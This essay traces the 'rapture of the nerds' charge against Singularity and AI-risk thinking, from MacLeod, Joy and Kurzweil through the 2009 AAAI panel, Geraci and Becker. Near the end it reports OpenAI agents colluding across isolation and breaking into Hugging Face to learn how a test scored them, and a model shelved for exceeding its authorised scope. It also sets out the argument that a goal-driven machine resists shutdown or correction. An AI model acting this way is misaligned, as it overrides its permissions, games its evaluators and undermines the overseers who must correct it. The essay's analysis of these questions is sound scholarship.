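The phrase was less dismissive in the novel than it later became, because MacLeod's nerds are right that they will become posthuman. The danger lies in what they do next. Hanson (2000) told the Extropians in *MacLeod's Cassini Division* that the book was well written and that "People like us are clearly the bad guys". Doctorow described his own novel's attitude as "measured ambivalence, rather than raw contempt".

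A 1999 review in the technology business magazine *Red Herring* put "Extropian life extensionists" in a list of American beliefs alongside survivalists and Old Testament literalists. *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2010), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, includes a remark by the comics writer Warren Ellis that he could think of only one science fiction writer besides Vinge who had invented a religion that was also a science fiction fantasy, L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology.

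### Joy's warning and Kurzweil's promise

In April 2000 *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation with Ray Kurzweil and an early copy of Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products, unlike bombs, might copy themselves. He also thought small groups might be able to build them without the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons require. Joy proposed "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies.

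Joy openly recalled *I, Robot* and *Star Trek* from his youth, and wondered why he hadn't worried sooner when disasters like the Borg were a staple of science fiction. Perhaps people who first meet a danger as entertainment keep treating it that way. His position made him hard to dismiss as a crank, and serious critics addressed his reasoning. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who wrote about technology and society, replied that he had considered machines in isolation from the institutions that would respond to them. Max More thought relinquishment was unworkable.

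Kurzweil took a much more hopeful view in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defined the Singularity more broadly than Vinge, as a period of technological change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, and he dated it to 2045. He based his case on what he called the law of accelerating returns, which says that progress grows exponentially because each generation of technology helps people build the next. When one technology reaches its limits, he argued, another replaces it.

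His arithmetic for computing runs as follows:

1. Imitating a human brain takes about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second, which $1,000 would buy by around 2020.
2. By 2045, $1,000 would buy about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations a second.
3. If people spend a trillion dollars on computers that year, they get 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>26</sup> = 10<sup>35</sup>.
4. Ten billion human brains manage 10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>16</sup> = 10<sup>26</sup>, so the new machines have a billion times their capacity.

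Going from the first step to the second in 25 years takes about 33 doublings, or one every nine months. Critics objected that nothing grows exponentially forever. The forecaster Theodore Modis thought real growth follows an S-shaped curve that flattens out. The neuroscientist David Linden replied that collecting data about the brain ever faster isn't the same as understanding it.

Kurzweil's predictions can be checked, unlike most prophecies. A gaming graphics card of 2020 gave about 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> standard calculations a second for each $1,000, so his figure was more than two hundred times too high, although such cards do the less precise arithmetic of neural networks much faster. His prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 has done better. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted for five minutes with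 both a person and the language model GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil had in mind a much longer and harder test.

Alex Beam of the *Boston Globe* combined both charges when he called Kurzweil's idea "a Buck Rogers vision of the hypothetical Christian Rapture". Kurzweil had himself used religious terms, writing that evolution moves towards qualities that people attribute to God and describing leaving biology behind as a spiritual undertaking.

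Kurzweil also recognised that AI might get out of control. He thought the best defence was to strengthen liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge, because machine minds would develop within human society and reflect its values. By 2005 the Singularity Institute disagreed with him about this. Yudkowsky thought a tolerant society would be no protection if the builders got the machine's goal wrong. Showing that computing will level off before 2045 would therefore refute Kurzweil's date but not the institute's warning, which doesn't depend on a date.

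### A shared platform at Stanford

The institute did much to blur this difference. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* names the institute, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel as the conference's founders. The first Summit took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Admission was free and there were about 1,800 seats, according to michaelroyames (2006) in *singularity summit at stanford*.

Kurzweil gave the keynote at the Singularity Summit at Stanford, and the other speakers included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, More, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Cory Doctorow was the only novelist among the speakers, and the organisers' announcement, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, introduced him as a novelist. It also quoted Todd Davies of Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, who said that some people considered the Singularity unlikely, or even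 dangerous and undesirable. Foresight Institute's *reserve now for summit with drexler kurzweil hofstadter thiel jurvetson etc moi* also listed Bill McKibben, an environmental writer who wanted people to stop well short of redesigning themselves.

Two weeks before the event, nemorathwald's blog post *The Singularity Summit* (2006) called the speakers "the most exciting lineup of Guests of Honor ever", using the term that science fiction conventions use for their star authors. Another post, *short attention span theater* (2006), showed photographs the day after the event and described how Hofstadter had used his own cartoons to attack Kurzweil's forecast of uploading. A third, *Is the singularity near?* (2006), found Hofstadter's talk as interesting as Kurzweil's. It also valued the talk by Sebastian Thrun, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory. Thrun said little about the Singularity and mostly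 described Stanley, his team's prize-winning driverless car.

The audience had heard a serious sceptic and a working engineer, but Kurzweil remained the public face of the event. The New Atlantis, a journal critical of transhumanism, reported that the host of the 2009 Summit in New York introduced him as the reason everyone was there. A few people tried and failed to start a standing ovation.

In *Superlativity Exposed* (2009), Dale Carrico grouped Kurzweil, Drexler, Moravec and Yudkowsky together and wrote that scientists outside their small circle did not take their larger claims seriously. He suggested looking at a citation index. That is reasonable advice for a reader who can't judge the arguments, but it is less useful here because the four men made different claims. Moravec was an established roboticist who welcomed the idea of machines replacing people, while Yudkowsky had no academic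 standing and was trying to prevent it.

### What the engineers and computer scientists concluded

In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional society for electrical engineers, published a special report on the Singularity. In it, the journalist John Horgan argued that science was nowhere near understanding how brains produce minds. He described the Singularity as "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and credited MacLeod with calling it the nerds' rapture. Many Singularity forecasts relied on Gordon Moore's observation about the growth of computer chips, but Moore said the Singularity would never happen. The report also included Vinge on the signs to watch for and Hanson's economic argument about growth rates, neither of which presented the Singularity as salvation.

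The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, set up a panel the same year and asked it to consider the "myths and potential realities" behind anxieties about AI's long-term future. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then the society's president, chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Members corresponded for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

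The chairs published an interim report that August. According to the summary in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The panel suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted attention to shift to nearer problems, including privacy, liability, machines that fake emotions, and malicious software that learns about its victims.

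The panel's members still agreed that research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its possible kinds, so that they could estimate the likelihood and risks of each. Hanson had asked for much the same in 1998.

Horvitz and Selman gave no calculation or argument for the low likelihood. The closest they came to a reason was remarking that AI scientists openly found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. They named Kurzweil as the best source for the utopian view, but for the catastrophic one they mentioned only "popular novels and movies" and the public's fears, not Good or Yudkowsky. A reader relying on their summary would have concluded that the warning came from popular fiction, although the book containing Yudkowsky's chapter had appeared the year before.

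Newspaper readers could get the opposite impression. John Markoff's article about the panel in the *New York Times* on 26 July 2009 ran under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

### Geraci's comparison with the apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most careful case for the religious reading in articles from 2008 and in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world with popular books by AI researchers, chiefly Moravec's *Mind Children* and *Robot* and two books by Kurzweil. He found that in both, people feel alienated from a world divided between good and bad, expect a new world to replace it soon, and look forward to new bodies fit to live there.

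The last column below applies his comparison to the Singularity Institute's position after 2002.

| Feature | Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the present | Evil rules, and the faithful suffer | Minds depend on slow, mortal bodies | Shared this complaint, but worried more about extinction |
| What guarantees the outcome | God has ordained it | Evolution and accelerating technology | Nothing; a badly designed AI would probably be fatal |
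| The new world | A heavenly kingdom | Virtual worlds, and eventually an intelligent universe | A very good future, if the builders choose the goal correctly |
| New bodies | Glorified and angelic | Robots or uploaded minds | Possible, but not the main concern |

The likeness is close for Moravec and Kurzweil, especially in the second row. A forecaster who says that progress will certainly continue, whatever anyone does, gives history the role that believers give God. The institute fits that row poorly because its members thought the result depended on work nobody had yet done. A defender of Geraci could answer that many religious movements have also believed that a small group must act to save the world, and Yudkowsky's plans in 2000 for a benevolent machine fit that description fairly well.

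Besides studying books, Geraci spent time among researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec worked, and interviewed users of the virtual world Second Life. Most of the roboticists gave little thought to these hopes in their daily work, but he argued that the popular books still benefited the field, because they brought it prestige and helped attract money. The books also promised believers an escape from death.

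Geraci's claim is about the effects of these beliefs, so it could be true whether or not the forecasts are. The part about funding is plausible but hard to prove, since governments have usually paid for robots for military and industrial reasons. The parallel with religion relies on resemblance, which is weak evidence because anyone who predicts an enormous change for the better will describe a flawed present and an improved future. Geraci's strongest evidence is the combination of several specific features, together with Kurzweil's own religious language.

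Some people inside the movement accepted that its ideas had religious ancestry but did not think this refuted them. Hughes argued in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* that the wish to transform human life radically is ancient, and that before the Enlightenment people could express it only through religion and magic. Broderick asked in 2012 whether the Singularity might be a secular mixture of the apocalypse and the second coming.

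### What an origin can settle

Hughes's point about magic suggests the standard reply, which is that the charge judges a belief by its origin, a mistake called the genetic fallacy. People once tried to prevent disease with charms and prayers, and the same wish later led them to vaccines, which work regardless of that history.

The warning about AI can also be made without Vinge, the Extropians or any novel. It starts from a very capable machine with a badly specified goal. Such a machine will achieve less of almost any goal if someone switches it off or changes the goal, so it has a reason to stop people from correcting their mistake.

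The mathematician Norbert Wiener made much of this argument in the journal *Science* in 1960. He warned that if people can't interfere efficiently with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they want. A critic has to challenge the reasoning itself. For example, a critic could point out that it assumes a machine that pursues goals persistently, which not every useful machine does.

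The origins of a belief still matter when the believer asks others to trust their judgement. Suppose that 90% of people who badly want to live forever would believe in a coming Singularity if the evidence for it were good, and 80% would if the evidence were poor. Learning that one of them believes in it should multiply the odds that the evidence is good by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. For people with no such wish, the figures might be 60% and 10%, and the odds would rise sixfold. The religious reading is therefore a reason to give less weight to enthusiasts' confidence and to check their evidence, particularly where it is thin, as it was for Clemmensen's dates.

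Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, claimed that people who predict a utopia always expect it before they die. Kurzweil, born in 1948, will be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the Singularity, and he has long taken large numbers of supplements in the hope of living that long. But in 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI and found no general tendency to place it just within the predictor's lifetime. More than a third put it roughly 15 to 25 years ahead. Both researchers had ties to the Singularity community, but others can easily check the dates and ages. Their result suggests that convention, or a wish to sound relevant, affected the dates more than fear of death did.

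The same scrutiny applies to sceptics, since AI researchers in 2009 had careers and budgets that public alarm could threaten. About five years later, in the slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that warnings of risk had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist. By then a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds, mainly, he said, because machine perception was finally starting to work. The argument for risk had not changed, but the machines had become easier to imagine.

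### "Professor of computer science"

The charge changed how the community presented itself. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, posted on LessWrong a history of ideas about AI risk that described Vinge as a novelist. Wei Dai asked him to add "professor of computer science", and he did. Dai wrote that "It's straight out of science fiction" was apparently a major reason for people to dismiss AI risk, so the extra words would probably help a lot.

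The new label was fair, although Vinge (1993) gave his address in *The Coming Technological Singularity* as the Department of Mathematical Sciences. The label made no difference to Vinge's reasoning, but Dai was dealing with readers who would use an author's job to decide whether to read on. Calling Vinge only a "novelist" would have misled them too.

The institute went further by handing the Summit over to Singularity University, the school associated with Kurzweil, and by dropping "Singularity" from its own name. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013 and now concentrated on mathematical research. Yudkowsky's rule against citing novels as evidence had a similar effect, whatever his reasons for it.

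Horvitz and Selman's panel also influenced later work, despite its reassuring conclusions. It inspired a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford, which Horvitz launched in 2014, and researchers who proposed a programme of safety work in 2015 cited it as a forerunner. Those researchers wrote about reliability and benefits to society, in language unlike that of science fiction.

### Becker's version, and the machines of 2026

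The science journalist Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, revived the charge in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that Silicon Valley's plans for superintelligence, space colonies and endless life belong to one "ideology of technological salvation". He says this ideology reduces every problem to a technical one, suits companies that need to keep growing, and promises escape from all limits, including death. In his view, people who fear superintelligence and people who long for it share an unsupported belief in godlike machines.

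Becker's claims about the culture are well supported. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has called Iain M. Banks's novels about a society run by benevolent machines formative, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has invoked them too. The men who now run AI companies also have far more money and power than the Extropians had, so their reading has larger consequences. Becker is most convincing about Mars, where radiation and poisonous soil are dangers regardless of anyone's enthusiasm. His case against warnings about AI is weaker. Yudkowsky's change of mind shows that optimists and pessimists share the premise that machines could greatly surpass people, but that premise may still be true.

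Critics also say, much as the 2009 panel did, that dramatic warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 with three survey experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured only opinions, so the warnings could still lead governments to spend their limited time on the wrong danger.

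Fiction may also affect AI systems themselves. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters on text with different amounts of discussion about AI behaving badly or well. More text about bad behaviour made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while extra text about good behaviour cut the rate from 45 to 9 per cent. The added documents were synthetic and the models were small by current standards. If the effect holds for larger models, stories about treacherous machines could make real ones slightly more likely to act that way. This would give developers a practical reason to care about such stories, but it would not make their plots more likely in general.

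The charge has lost most of its force as a reason not to take loss of control seriously. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test scored them. This was the sort of unexpected behaviour that the panel had recommended studying, though not an attempt to take over the world, and few of the panel's members probably expected it on this scale.

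The evidence on an intelligence explosion is less clear. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The company's own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work. Machines now help to design their successors, which the panel discussed as something that might happen "one day". It is still unknown whether each improvement makes the next one easier, as Good's argument requires. None of this supports uploading or immortality, the beliefs that "rapture" describes best.

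Warnings about AI now also come from leaders of the industry. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some of these endorsements were not independent of the older community. Shane Legg of DeepMind, who also signed, had argued with Yudkowsky in blog comments fifteen years earlier. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, offers more independent support, because he became worried late and said that the abilities of recent systems had changed his mind.

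Sceptics answer that a company which calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. This is a fair reason to discount such claims when the company gives up nothing by making them, but it explains less well why a company would hold back a product it could sell. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.
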